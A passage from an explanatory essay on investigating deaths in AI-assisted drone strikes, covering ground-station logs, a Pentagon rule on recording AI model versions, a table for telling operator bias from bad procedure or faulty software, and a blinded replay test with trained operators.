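Keeping logs has drawbacks, because an enemy who captured a ground station could learn from them how a unit chooses targets, and a small FPV team has limited storage and unreliable links. The team could encrypt its recordings and upload them after the mission. The drone usually doesn't survive, but the ground station can keep what the pilot saw in the goggles, including the moment when jamming cut the picture.

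The Pentagon already imposes a similar duty on software teams. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The rule does not cover strike decisions, where conditions are harder, but it weakens any claim that tracking versions is inherently impractical.

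A badly designed log could add to the problem that Elish describes. If it stores every movement of the operator's mouse but not the order that set a 30-second limit, investigators will easily prove that the operator rushed but will have to rely on people's memories to establish the commander's part. A mandatory log should therefore include orders, queue lengths and confidence settings, and who approved them. A copy should go automatically to an office outside the unit, since the people under investigation would otherwise control the evidence.

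### The records an investigator needs

A record of the click that led to a death will rarely show whether the operator, the procedure or the system was at fault. An investigator needs records that would differ depending on which of these was at fault.

| Record | Suggests operator bias | Suggests a bad procedure | Suggests a faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views available and opened | Contrary evidence was available and the operator ignored it | Orders discouraged opening it | The view failed to load or showed old video |
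| Time allowed and used | Most of the time went unused | The time was too short for the required checks | The screen froze or responded late |
| Orders and checklists | Operators were free to reject the label | Operators had to accept labels above a set score | The software did not follow the approved settings |
| Software version and test results | The label was a known type of error covered in training | Commanders used the system where tests had gone badly | Accuracy was well below the tested level |
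| Results on planted test cases | This operator accepts far more wrong labels than colleagues | The whole unit accepts them | Errors rose after an update |
| Crew messages | The operator dismissed a colleague's doubt | Nobody had a duty to pass the doubt on | The message never arrived |

More than one column may apply. A wrong label alone does not prove a fault, because even software that works as designed makes some mistakes. The investigator has to compare the software's performance with the accuracy that the official accepted, using the same version in similar terrain.

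To help separate the causes, the investigator could show the original video to 40 trained operators who have not heard about the strike, and give a random half of them the software's label. If 12 of the 20 with the label approve the strike, and only 4 of the 20 without it do, the label probably led operators to make the mistake. If 16 in each group approve, the video was misleading. If only 2 approve even with the label, the original operator's decision was unusual, and the investigator should look more closely at that person's training, fatigue and earlier decisions.

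A third group could receive the label and three extra minutes. If far fewer of them approve, the time limit is a likely cause. The replay can't reproduce the fear of letting soldiers down, and people who know they are taking part in an inquiry will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary night. The replay also requires the unit to have saved exactly what the operator saw, along with the views the operator didn't open.
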